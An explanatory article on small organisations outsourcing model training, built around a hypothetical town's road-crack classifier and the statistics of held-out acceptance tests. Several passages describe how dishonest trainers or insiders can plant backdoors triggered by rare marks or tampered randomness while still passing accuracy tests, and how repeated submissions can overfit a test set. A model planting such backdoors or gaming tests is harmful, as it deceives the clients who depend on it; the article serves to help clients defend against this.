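# Outsourced deep learning training by small organisations, and how far they can trust the model they get back

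## What does it mean to outsource the training of a model?

In outsourced training, one organisation, the client, relies on another, the trainer, to produce a machine-learning model for the client's use. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers on examples. This takes machines, staff and data that many organisations lack, and cloud companies have for years sold training to them as "machine learning as a service". The client typically receives a file of numbers that nobody can read the way an engineer reads a drawing.

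A hypothetical town has a camera on one of its vans and wants a program that sorts photographs of damaged road into four classes: lengthwise cracks, crosswise cracks, alligator cracking (a net-like pattern), and potholes. Its road crew has labelled 20,000 photographs. The town keeps 1,000 of them to itself, sends the other 19,000 to a trainer, and decides in advance to reject any model that sorts fewer than 94% of the 1,000 correctly.

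The town does not exist, but the task does. Arya, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *RDD2022*, published 47,420 road photographs from six countries, with more than 55,000 marked instances of the same four kinds of damage, and suggested that municipalities could use them for cheap monitoring of their roads. (Real photographs often show several kinds of damage at once. The town's, for simplicity, show one each.)

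### What training does

A photograph enters a neural network as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. In the town's case, the network outputs four numbers, one per class, which add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. The program reports the class with the largest number. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early and influential paper on dishonest trainers, writes the network as a function F(x; Θ), where x is the input and Θ is the set of all the weights.

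Inside the network the calculation goes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights w, adds some further adjustable numbers b (people usually count these among the weights too), and passes each result through a simple function φ:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

One common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Somebody has to choose φ, the number of layers and their sizes before training starts. These choices make up the architecture, and training normally does not change them.

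Training itself needs examples with known answers, which is why the field calls this kind of learning supervised. A loss function L measures how far the network's output for an example x lies from the right answer z. The aim is to find the weights that make the total loss over all S examples as small as possible:

Θ* = arg min Σ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ), summing over i = 1, …, S

For the town, S is 19,000. In practice the computer usually starts from random weights and takes a small batch of photographs. For each weight, it works out whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss on that batch. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch, repeating this thousands of times. This method, called stochastic gradient descent, almost never reaches Θ*. Finding Θ* exactly is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method can do it in reasonable time for a network of useful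 size. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that even an honest trainer may therefore return weights other than the best ones.

That means the client has no correct answer to compare the delivered model with. Even two honest runs of the same job normally produce different weights. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences to the order of the training examples, the random alterations (such as crops and flips) that trainers make to extend a dataset, and small numerical discrepancies between chips and compilers. If the town hired two honest trainers and got two different files of weights, the difference would not be grounds for suspecting either.

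### Why the town keeps 1,000 photographs back

A network with millions of weights can nearly memorise its training examples. It would then score almost perfectly on the town's 19,000 photographs but might do badly on next week's. So the client tests the model on a held-out set of examples, which were not used in training but come from the same source as the data the model will process in use.

Keeping the two sets separate takes care, because a camera on a moving van photographs the same pothole several times. *Pixel-Level Pavement Distress Assessment Using Instance Segmentation* (2026) describes road images that researchers took with an iPhone on the front of a vehicle. They ran a filter to reduce repeated views of the same stretch, and three assistants then checked the frames and removed the remaining duplicates. If the town skips this step, near-copies of training photographs end up among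 its 1,000 test photographs, and the score rises even though the model is no better.

Ambiguous labels also limit how well a model can score. The same researchers found stains, painted markings and manhole edges that could be mistaken for cracks, and webs of cracks that one person might label as a single alligator crack and another as several straight ones. Even an excellent model's output will differ from some of these labels, so a threshold of 100% would make no sense.

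Trainers usually report their own accuracy figure, and the client should know how it was measured. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* describes a service that trains image classifiers on a customer's labelled pictures, and says the algorithm calculates its accuracy "by testing itself on the same images". That wording is probably imprecise. In *Model selection metric in Custom Vision*, a question on Microsoft's support site, GGG9 cites another Microsoft page as saying that the service uses k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and uses each part to test a model trained on the others.

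Google's comparable service divides the images into a training set, a validation set for checking results during training, and a test set for the final figures, according to Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models*. The service will split the images itself if the customer prefers. These methods are reasonable and may be enough for a client that trusts its provider, but they all use photographs that the provider already has. A client that wants an independent check has to test the model on a held-out set that it never uploaded.

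### Four ways of handing over the work

"Outsourcing" covers very different arrangements. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cyber-security agencies of eight countries, is meant for organisations ranging from those that hand over only their training data to those that develop in-house. Within that range, this section distinguishes four arrangements by what the client gives up.

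A client that outsources training gives up the least control if it only **rents computers**. It writes the training program, or uses a free one, and runs it on a cloud company's machines. The cloud company makes no decisions about the training, but it controls the machines, so it could in principle interfere with what runs on them.

With a **managed service**, the client sends data and a specification, and the service runs the training program. In the version Jia and colleagues study, the client chooses the architecture, the training algorithm, the number of steps, the learning rate (the size of each update), the batch size and, optionally, the starting weights.

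A specification can also be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the computation. In *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing outsourced work on existing models, the client publishes a task that fixes the initial weights, the dataset, the batch order, the update rule, the random numbers and the numerical configuration.

Services for beginners require much less from the customer. A customer who follows Google Cloud's *Train an image classification model* selects a dataset and the automatic training method, enters a name, optionally adjusts the data split, and starts training. Custom Vision offers variants of its algorithm for different subjects, such as landmarks or retail items. Microsoft warns that the service is not the best choice for detecting subtle differences such as minor cracks, a limitation that matters for the town. Because the customer sends a dataset and hardly any specification,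 these products closely resemble the next arrangement.

Outsourcing the training of a model means hiring a vendor who also chooses the method. A client without machine-learning staff has little choice, since it could not write a specification. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) distinguish clients who buy computing power from clients who buy expertise, and they consider the second group considerably harder to protect. This seems right, because nobody can check whether the trainer followed a procedure that the client never specified.

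**Adapting a pretrained model** is also a form of outsourcing, though it may not feel like one. The client downloads a model that somebody else trained for general use and fine-tunes it, either by training the weights a little further on its own examples or by replacing and retraining only the last few layers. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that a few hours on a single graphics processor were often enough for very good results. The town could plausibly manage that by itself, but the finished model would still start from a stranger's training run, which the town had no part in specifying. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that only a few laboratories in the world train the large general-purpose models on which everyone else relies.

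| Arrangement | Data | Code | Randomness | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting computers | Client | Client | Client, through its own code | Client, though they sit on the provider's machines |
| Managed service | Client chooses, trainer holds a copy | Trainer runs it, to the client's specification if there is one | Trainer, unless the specification fixes it | Trainer produces them, then returns or keeps them |
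| Vendor who chooses the method | Client supplies, vendor may add or drop examples | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor produces them, the contract settles who keeps them |
| Adapting a pretrained model | Original trainer at first, client for the fine-tuning | Original trainer at first, client for the fine-tuning | Original trainer at first, client for the fine-tuning | Client, but starting from the original trainer's |

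The table about control has a column for randomness because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that the trainer can trigger at will) by tampering only with the random numbers, even while following the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. The proof covers certain kinds of model and relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. A possible defence is for the client to supply the random numbers, which is simple enough for a client with a full specification but of little use to one whose vendor wrote the code.

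These arrangements can be combined, and a client gives up the most control when it fine-tunes a provider's private model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with clients who supply the data and settings but never get access to the weights, so they depend on the provider for the training and for every answer afterwards. OpenAI's *Deprecations* illustrates this dependence. From 6 January 2027, the company's remaining fine-tuning customers can no longer start new jobs on its self-serve platform, and their existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft's Custom Vision will also close, in September 2028, but its customers can export their models and run them offline.

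### The exchange and its acceptance rule

Gu and colleagues reduced outsourced training to an exchange between two parties, and later work has largely kept their outline. The client settles on an architecture and sends the trainer a description of it. Liu and colleagues spell out that the training data and the other settings go along too. The trainer sends back weights Θ′. The client does not fully trust the trainer, so it measures the accuracy A of the returned model on its held-out set D, which the trainer has never seen, and accepts the model only if

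A(F(·; Θ′), D) ≥ a*

where a* is the acceptance threshold. (Both papers call D a validation set, which invites confusion with the validation set in Google's service, where the provider has the data.) For the town a* is 94%. A model that gets 940 of the 1,000 photographs right is in, and one that gets 939 right goes back.

The client judges the returned parameters Θ′ only by this one score. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, a dishonest trainer can add its own examples, mislabel them, change the learning rate or batch size, or set the weights by hand. Its only constraints are that it must keep the client's architecture and reach the required score a*. Gu and colleagues built networks that meet both conditions but misbehave when an image contains a chosen mark.

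The rule appeals to a small client because running a finished network on 1,000 photographs takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it, and the client doesn't need to understand how the network works.

Choosing a value for a* is harder than the formula suggests. Gu and colleagues mention that it could come from the client's own knowledge or requirements, the accuracy of a simpler model that the client trains in-house, or a service-level agreement with the trainer. The town might know how often two of its inspectors agree about a photograph, or how many wrong call-outs its repair budget can cover. If it trained a small model on an office computer and got 85% accuracy, it could fairly expect a paid trainer to do better, but it wouldn't know how much better. An agreed figure is only as reliable as the knowledge it is based on. The trainer has an interest in a low figure, and a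 client with neither experience nor a model of its own has little basis for negotiating a higher one. In every case, a* is an estimate of what an honest and competent trainer could achieve. The client may accept careless work if the estimate is too low, or reject a trainer who did nothing wrong if it is too high.

### Who might be dishonest

The formal papers speak of a single untrusted trainer. Behind that word there may be several firms and a good many people.

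The provider itself might cheat as a matter of policy. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that one motive could be to sell access to its hidden control over a model. They add that a provider who feared the consequences would want the tampering to stay undetectable.

An employee of a training provider might tamper with a model while acting alone. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance had confirmed it dismissed an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models. ByteDance was training the models for itself, not for a client, but an insider at a training provider could have the same kind of access.

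The provider may also pass part of the work to subcontractors the client has never heard of, and NCSC-NZ advises organisations to find out who they are. In the same guidance, it warns that a provider can introduce weaknesses through its own suppliers, a cyber incident, or resources it shares among its customers. An intruder who gets in by one of these routes can attack the model without touching the data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists control of the source code, including the random number generator and third-party libraries, among an attacker's possible capabilities. It notes that an attacker can use this control to plant a backdoor, particularly when training is outsourced.

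The same weights get the same score on the town's test whichever of these people altered them, but what the town can do about it depends heavily on who did. A penalty clause may deter a provider, but it will not deter an intruder. An honest provider with a dishonest technician or an intruder in its network is also a victim, so it has good reason to help the town check the work.

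## Why do small companies and local governments outsource training?

The town could avoid a dishonest trainer by training the model itself. In technical papers, researchers have tended to assume that small organisations lack the computing power to do this. Gu and colleagues, for instance, started their 2017 paper by observing that training a large network could take weeks on many processors. People who run AI projects for local governments mostly say instead that they have nobody who knows how to train a model.

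Wan and Sieber (2025), in *To “In-House” or To Outsource?*, surveyed representatives of 28 municipal AI projects in Canada and found six factors that influence whether a municipality builds its own system or outsources. The main reason for outsourcing was insufficient in-house expertise. Funding and data sharing were problems for both in-house and outsourced projects. The lack of AI-specific regulation left in-house teams with little guidance but some freedom, and made outsourcing contracts harder to write. Respondents thought an outsourced system was harder to explain and trust, and harder to maintain. So the municipalities that outsourced probably did so because they had to, not because they expected to understand the system better.

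A chapter of Wan's master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption in Canadian Local Governments* (2023), gives more detail on what appears to be the same survey. Wan approached 119 people and received 28 responses, 26 of them from a group that already met every month to discuss municipal AI. Most of the projects (64%) had not got past the pilot stage. The survey's percentages may not be representative, because they come from a small number of people, most of whom were already interested in AI.

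### Expertise

The respondents who developed their projects fully in-house typically had at least two data scientists on staff. Of those who outsourced or planned to, 64% told Wan that they had "zero in-house expertise", and some had so little idea of how to begin that outsourcing was their only option. (The outsourcing group includes everyone who did not work fully in-house, so it takes in ready-made purchases and collaborations with universities as well as paid trainers.)

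For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven U.S. cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. The sample leaned towards large cities, so the proportion among small towns is probably higher.

Three of Wan's respondents had difficulty finding suitable people to hire, and one doubted that the city could match private-sector pay. Wan describes Edmonton, a city of about a million people with a data science team of seven, as a rare case.

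A town with little training work may spend less by outsourcing it than by hiring an employee, who draws a salary all year. According to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, contractors can cost three to four times as much per person as government employees. At those ratios, a contractor is still cheaper for a town that needs less than three or four months of skilled work a year, and a single road classifier might need only a few weeks. The comparison is rough, since a training company may charge a fixed price rather than a rate per person.

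The OECD warns, however, of a vicious cycle in which governments that rely heavily on suppliers lose, over time, the skills they need to understand what suppliers are offering and pay a fair price for it.

### Computing power and the cost of a small job

Computing power is a serious obstacle for a client that trains a large network from scratch. The network has to learn to recognise edges and textures before it can distinguish a crack from a shadow, and this takes many passes over a large number of photographs.

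A pretrained model already has most of this in its weights. Suppose that it reduces each photograph to 2,048 numbers before its last layer, as one widely used design does. The town can discard the old last layer, which sorts everyday objects, and put in a new one with four outputs. Each output needs 2,048 weights and one added number, so the town has to train

4 × (2,048 + 1) = 8,196

numbers, and it can leave the other 20 million or more as they are. Since those never change, the computer can run each photograph through the large part of the network once, store the 2,048 results, and fit the small layer to them. An ordinary office computer can manage that. The result may not be good enough for fine cracks, which look little like everyday objects, and then the town would have to adjust the rest of the weights too. This is the version for which Gu and colleagues' few hours on a graphics processor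 is a reasonable guide.

Language models allow a similar economy. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights W untouched and adds to it the product of two thin tables, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096):

W′ = W + BA

The client trains only A and B, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the about 16.8 million in W. Computing time falls much less than the number of trained values does, because every training step still has to run the whole model, but the job needs far less memory and may fit on one processor instead of several.

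A rough calculation suggests that the town would spend far more on staff time than on computing. Even if each training run takes 20 hours on a rented graphics processor at $10 an hour, and the town needs ten runs to get a satisfactory model, the computing costs $2,000. If a skilled employee costs $60 an hour, including overheads, and works six 40-hour weeks preparing the data, finding out why runs failed, and testing, the labour costs $14,400. These figures are assumptions, not quoted prices, but computing would have to cost about seven times as much to match the cost of labour.

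Wan asked respondents to rate five technical challenges from 1 to 5. Computing infrastructure had the lowest average, 3.0. In-house expertise and the difficulty of judging whether an outsourced system was fit for use tied for the highest, at 3.5, and two data problems fell in between. The half-point gap is small given how few people answered and how widely their answers varied (the standard deviations ran from 1.0 to 1.3). Their comments are more informative. One city had no dedicated server, so its staff ran AI programs on a local machine, which crashed. The same respondent complained that the city's systems were "very rigid" and that the team could not make adjustments itself. Others had to wait for tests and approvals before they could install software, so cheap cloud computing would do little for them unless their IT department let them use it.

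Computing power no longer looks like the main constraint on a job of the town's size. It still is for anyone who wants to train a large general-purpose model from scratch, but a small town has no reason to do that.

### Data and labels

Fine-tuning reduces the number of examples a client needs, but somebody still has to label them. If the town's road crew spent 20 seconds labelling each photograph, 20,000 would take 111 hours.

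Edmonton had a much larger version of this problem. Sieber, Brandusescu and van Geuns (2026), in *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up*, describe how the city's remote wildlife cameras collected more than 2 million images, which the city could not inspect and label itself. It turned to the University of Alberta, where volunteers labelled about 200,000. Some of the pictures accidentally showed people, which raised privacy concerns. The city then developed a program that first separated pictures of wildlife from all others, including those of people, so that the volunteers reviewed only the wildlife pictures.

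Edmonton was short of labour, and outsiders could supply it. Outsiders are less useful when data are missing or labels depend on local knowledge. Two data scientists told Wan about AI projects that their organisations had launched without adequate data, a problem that more training cannot fix. A company that has never worked with the town's road crew would also need to be told how the crew labels ambiguous cracks. Five of Wan's respondents worried about privacy, particularly when sharing data with vendors. For some clients, data are therefore a reason to keep the work in-house.

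### Speed, upkeep and the ease of buying

Sieber and colleagues list faster implementation, access to private-sector technology and continuing support as benefits of outsourcing. Faster implementation is plausible if the alternative is to recruit a data scientist first, but they give no timings, and outside help can also waste time. One of Wan's respondents took a project in-house after a consultant failed to deliver what the city wanted. Another city found that an algorithm it received from a student wasn't useful.

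Upkeep is another motive. The model's accuracy could fall if the town bought a new camera or started using a different road surface, and somebody would then have to retrain it. Two of Wan's respondents noted that a city may budget for development but then need more money for data storage, training and support. A vendor that promises to maintain the model may therefore appeal to the town, although Wan and Sieber's respondents expected maintenance to be harder with an outsourced system.

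A model built in-house can depend on a single employee. London, Ontario, developed a model to predict who was at risk of chronic homelessness. When one member of staff left, technical maintenance and oversight of the model faltered, according to Sieber and colleagues. A small town that hired a single data scientist would take the same risk.

Buying can also be easier than hiring. One of Wan's respondents suggested that local governments may have separate budgets for permanent employees and consultants. Johnson and colleagues found that city employees could often make purchases below a certain amount at their own discretion, sometimes without the IT department knowing. There is no such shortcut for creating a permanent post. But a lack of money can lead organisations either to outsource or to work in-house. Half of Wan's outsourcing group said they had too little money to develop AI and hire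 staff for it, while almost half of those driven to work in-house said they could not afford to outsource.

### Surveys of AI use in general

There is less evidence about small companies, and most of it covers AI use in general, including ready-made chatbots. That evidence can show what small firms lack, but not why a firm that wants its own model would pay someone else to train it.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects the fullest figures, but they are easy to misread. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, explains what they measure. In 2025, 17.0% of EU firms with 10 to 49 staff used AI, against 55.03% of firms with 250 or more. Among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 70.31% gave a lack of expertise as a reason. That group is 11.1% of all the firms covered, so firms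 that gave this reason make up 7.76% of the total. Eurostat does not cover firms with fewer than ten people, which are the least likely to have a specialist.

Firms cite cost less often than a lack of expertise or data. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports that among firms with 50 to 249 staff, 10.51% cited a lack of expertise, 6.51% cited a lack of data, and 5.67% cited cost. The cost figure covers costs of any kind, not only computing.

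American local governments gave similar answers in *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2024), a survey by ICMA, an association of local government managers. The 635 respondents, mostly chief administrators or their deputies, could name up to three barriers to adopting AI. They most often named lack of awareness or understanding (76.5%), and many more named too few trained staff (53.3%) than insufficient funding (39.5%).

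Spain's statistical office, INE, provides more direct evidence about training because it asks how firms obtained their AI. Employees had developed it at 21.77% of the firms with 10 to 49 staff and 33.89% of those with 250 or more. The other firms did not necessarily all outsource training. For example, INE has a separate category for modified commercial packages, and a firm could modify a package without commissioning a model.

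### Doing without a trainer

Many small clients may not need to outsource training. In-house development was the most common plan among Wan's respondents, closely followed by collaboration with outside partners. Their projects included logistic regression and random forests, older statistical methods that an analyst can often run on an office computer. One respondent thought most cities would get the best return from an ordinary database query.

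Since 2022, Laval, a Quebec city of more than 400,000 people, has been building tools that let employees without AI training write applications. Sieber and colleagues report that some city services used Microsoft's Automated ML, which automatically builds and trains models, and Facebook's forecasting tool, Prophet.

The town is well placed to do something similar because it has its labels, it can add photographs from the public RDD2022 collection, and fine-tuning is cheap. If one employee is willing to spend some weeks learning how, the town can probably manage without a trainer. Clients with less common needs will find it harder. The National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025) cautions that off-the-shelf tools for the specific needs of state and local agencies often do not exist yet.

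Even a client that works in-house depends on outsiders. Some of the projects reported as in-house in the Canadian survey may have used automated services, in which a cloud company runs the training. Sieber and colleagues add that many applications, especially in computer vision and chatbots, rely on large platform companies, and that a municipality has much less bargaining power with them than with a local vendor. If the town replaced only the last layer of a pretrained model, it would have trained 8,196 of the numbers in its classifier, and outsiders would have trained the other 20 million or more.

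### What city employees could check

A client that outsources because it lacks expertise will also have trouble checking what it receives. The employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed talked a good deal about this, though most were buying finished products rather than commissioning a model. Vendors often refused to show them the weights or the training data, or to break accuracy down by demographic group, often citing intellectual property. Cities had to sign a contract before they could try systems that vendors kept behind a paywall.

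Even when vendors shared performance information, it did not always help cities judge a product. Vendors measured performance on their own private datasets, so a city could not compare one product with another. A privacy manager said that her department asked vendors for their R-squared value (a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data) but did not know what counted as a good one. In another city that required a review of every AI purchase, an official rejected a product because the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere could not reject products, and purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards.

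Some cities ran their own tests. One had bought a gunshot detection system from a vendor that neither shared evaluations nor explained how to do them, so city staff developed their own measures and monitored the system. The town would be better placed to run tests, since it would receive the model's weights and already has 1,000 labelled photographs to test them on.

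## What does a test on held-out data prove, and what does it leave open?

By running a returned model on its 1,000 photographs, the town learns exactly how well the model does on those photographs, but it wants to know how well the model will do on the ones its van takes next year. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the institute's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and warns that they may differ meaningfully. The town can only estimate generalized accuracy, with a margin of error.

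### How precise the score is

Suppose the model is right on a share p of all the photographs the van might take, and the town picks n of them at random for its test. The measured share varies from one draw to another. Its typical deviation from p is called the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the model gets 950 of the 1,000 test examples right, the town can use 0.95 as an estimate of the unknown true accuracy p. The standard error is then √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. In roughly 95% of random samples of this size, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way.

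Hoeffding's inequality gives a more cautious answer, which holds for any model and any sample size. The chance that the measured accuracy is off by e or more is at most 2exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01) at 95% confidence (d = 0.05), the town would need about 18,400 photographs, nearly all it has.

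That figure is pessimistic, because the inequality also has to cover a model that is right only half the time. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Hoeffding's bound is extremely loose when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Judging by the standard error, about 1,800 photographs would give the same one-point margin for a model that is 95% accurate. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) sets out several bounds, including one that accounts for how much the results vary. With 50 errors in 1,000, Hoeffding's bound puts the true error rate below 8.9% at 95% confidence, and the variance-aware bound, in the form Gorriz uses for experiments, puts it below 6.9%.

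All these formulas assume that the photographs are independent draws, which is doubtful for pictures taken from a moving van. If the 1,000 photographs came from 200 streets, five from each, and the model's errors within a street had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The test would then be equivalent to one with about 455 independent photographs, and the margin would be 2 points. The k-fold scores that some providers report have a similar weakness. Gorriz points out that the models behind these scores share much of their training data, so the folds are not independent experiments, and simple confidence intervals can be too narrow.

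Sampling error also affects who passes. The town accepts a model that gets at least 940 photographs right, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that for each true accuracy:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 92% | 1% |
| 93% | 12% |
| 94% | 53% |
| 95% | 93% |
| 96% | over 99% |

If the threshold equals the model's true accuracy, about half of honest models fail. The town could protect itself by demanding 953 correct answers, since a model with a true accuracy of 94% would reach that less than 5% of the time. But an honest trainer whose model has a true accuracy of 95% would then fail more often than not, which matters if payment depends on the result. Only a bigger test set reduces both risks at once, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many photographs.

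Still, the test is good at catching plainly bad work. A model with a true accuracy of 85% has practically no chance of getting 940 right.

### Inputs too rare for the test to contain

Suppose a model goes wrong whenever a certain unusual mark appears on the road, and that such a mark turns up naturally in one photograph in a million. The chance that 1,000 random photographs include at least one is

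1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. Even if one did turn up, the town would count 51 errors instead of 50. The count varies by about seven from one draw to the next anyway, so nobody would notice.

The van will take many more photographs than the town tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that a rare kind of input, with share ε, is absent from m tests but appears at least once in N later uses:

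(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If the van covers 500 kilometres of road every month and takes a picture every five metres, N is 1.2 million a year. The formula then gives about a 70% chance that the failure escapes the test and occurs within a year, even if nobody tries to cause it. One wrongly sorted photograph would hardly matter to a road department, but one wrong answer from a medical or security system might.

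Testing more photographs is impractical. The town would need about 3 million for a 95% chance of including even one such photograph, and labelling them at 20 seconds each would take one person more than eight years.

A client might instead try to extrapolate from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for language models. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then projects how the highest of these probabilities will grow as queries accumulate. Its experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and it needs some sign of the failures in the test data. If the rare failures belong to a separate component that never appears in the test, as in the formula from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, there is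 no trend to project.

Average accuracy puts a bound on how often a model fails on ordinary inputs, but it gives no information about inputs that someone chooses later. The one-in-a-million figure is how often the mark appears by chance, but someone who knows about the mark can paint it on the road whenever they want.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The classifier is accurate when the bank tests it on held-out customers. But the trainer has built in a way to get any loan approved, and sells applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Such altered inputs must be very rare among ordinary applications, or the backdoor would affect the measured accuracy. The bank should therefore expect a competently backdoored model to score well, as did the networks that Gu and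 colleagues built.

### Conditions for a valid test

Even as a measure of ordinary accuracy, the score is valid only if the test examples stay secret, resemble the data the model will see in use, have correct labels, and are not used to choose among many submissions. A small organisation can easily break any of these conditions without noticing.

**Secrecy** usually fails because people share files for convenience. All 20,000 photographs may sit in one shared folder, so the employee who sends the trainer a link sends the test set too. Or the model fails, and a helpful employee emails the trainer the photographs it got wrong. A trainer who has the labelled test set can train on it and score nearly 100% with a poor model. A less obvious leak occurs if the model runs on the trainer's own server, because the trainer then receives every test photograph the town submits. The trainer doesn't receive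 the labels, but can pay someone to label the photographs before the next round of testing.

**Resemblance to future use** is harder to secure, because conditions may change. *ResiliFlow* (2026), which describes a system for inspecting roads and other transport infrastructure, cautions that high benchmark scores do not establish safe operation in a new city, where weather and other conditions can differ. If the town took all its photographs in one dry June, its test set contains no wet roads. If a fifth of next year's photographs show wet roads, and the model gets 80% of those right and 95% of the rest, its accuracy for the year would be 92%. That is below the threshold, even though the June test was honest and correctly calculated.

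**Wrong labels** can make a good model look bad. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and 3% of the test labels are wrong for unrelated reasons. The model disagrees with nearly all of the wrong labels, so it scores about 94.1% and only just passes. Such error rates are plausible. For *Automated Road Distress Detection Using Vision Transformers and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025), researchers found the annotations in a public set of 2,300 road images incomplete and inconsistent, and annotated 1,000 of the images again by hand. By contrast, *YOLO26-RD* (2026) describes a company where a pavement engineer labels each frame and a second engineer reviews it. A small town may not have time to recheck all 20,000 photographs, but it can recheck its test set. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 photographs take less than six hours.

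Consistent labelling mistakes are worse than random ones. If the road crew always labels faint alligator cracking as lengthwise cracks, the model learns this mistake from the training labels, and the test counts it as correct because the test labels contain it too. So somebody outside the crew should do the second review.

Reusing the test weakens it because a model can pass by luck. A model with a true accuracy of 93% has a 12% chance of passing. If the town tested ten such models whose errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be about 70%.

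A client can allow for this if it knows in advance how many models it will test. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets an exercise in which 20 teams submit classifiers, and the organiser wants 95% confidence that the winner's test error is no more than 5 points below its true error. Hoeffding's inequality, with the failure probability divided by 20, gives a requirement of about 1,200 examples, only about twice the 600 needed for a single classifier.

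This calculation fails if the trainer adjusts each new submission in response to the last score. A trainer could submit many random variations, keep those that scored well, and combine them by majority vote. The combination would fit the chance quirks of the test set even though the trainer had never seen it. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, the possible error after k submissions is at most on the order of √(log k / n) if the models do not depend on earlier scores. If the models do depend on them, the guarantee is exponentially worse in k and becomes worthless once k reaches n.

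Detailed feedback makes such attacks easier. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random rules for choosing between two models. In one version they saw only new record scores, and in the other they saw the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. At the 90th percentile of trials, the gap between scores on the reused test and on fresh data averaged 4.1 points with record scores and 8.4 with task-by-task results.

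But those attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and a town would notice if its trainer sent thousands of models. Ordinary reuse of test data also seems fairly safe. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle and, according to Allouah and Duchi's summary, found little evidence of severe overfitting. Allowing two or three resubmissions probably weakens the test only slightly, provided the town tells the trainer only whether the model passed.

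*The Ladder* (2015) describes how Kaggle splits its test set, using one part for scores during the competition and the other to rank the final submissions. The town could do the same by splitting its photographs into two sets of 500, but the margin of error on each would grow to about 1.9 points. Since its van takes new pictures all the time, the town would do better to label a fresh 1,000 for the final decision.

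### Classes, subgroups and hard cases

An overall score can hide seriously poor performance on a small class. Suppose 50 of the town's 1,000 photographs show potholes. A model that recognises only 30 of them but classifies 97% of the other 950 correctly scores about 95% and passes comfortably, although potholes may well be the damage the town most needs to find. Scoring each class separately would reveal the problem.

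The separate counts are less precise, because each depends on only a few photographs. A table in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) shows how many positive cases a client needs to estimate, within 5 percentage points and at 90% confidence, what share of them a classifier finds. The client needs 99 if the share is around 90%, and 170 if it is around 80%. The total number of examples does not matter. With potholes in 5% of its photographs, the town would need about 2,000 random pictures to get 99. It could also send someone to photograph potholes, as long as it kept those pictures out of the overall score, because they would over-represent potholes.

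Subgroups cause the same difficulty. Perhaps a tenth of the photographs show an older district with concrete roads, where the model's error rate is 9%, against 4% elsewhere. Overall it is 95.5% accurate and will very likely pass. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the measured difference:

s² = p₁(1 − p₁) / (nπ) + p₀(1 − p₀) / (n(1 − π))

Here π is the subgroup's share of the test set, and p₁ and p₀ are the error rates inside and outside the subgroup. For the town, s is about 2.9 points. If the town flagged only differences of at least two standard errors, it would miss this real five-point difference more often than not. A lower threshold would flag more differences due to chance, especially if the town compared many districts.

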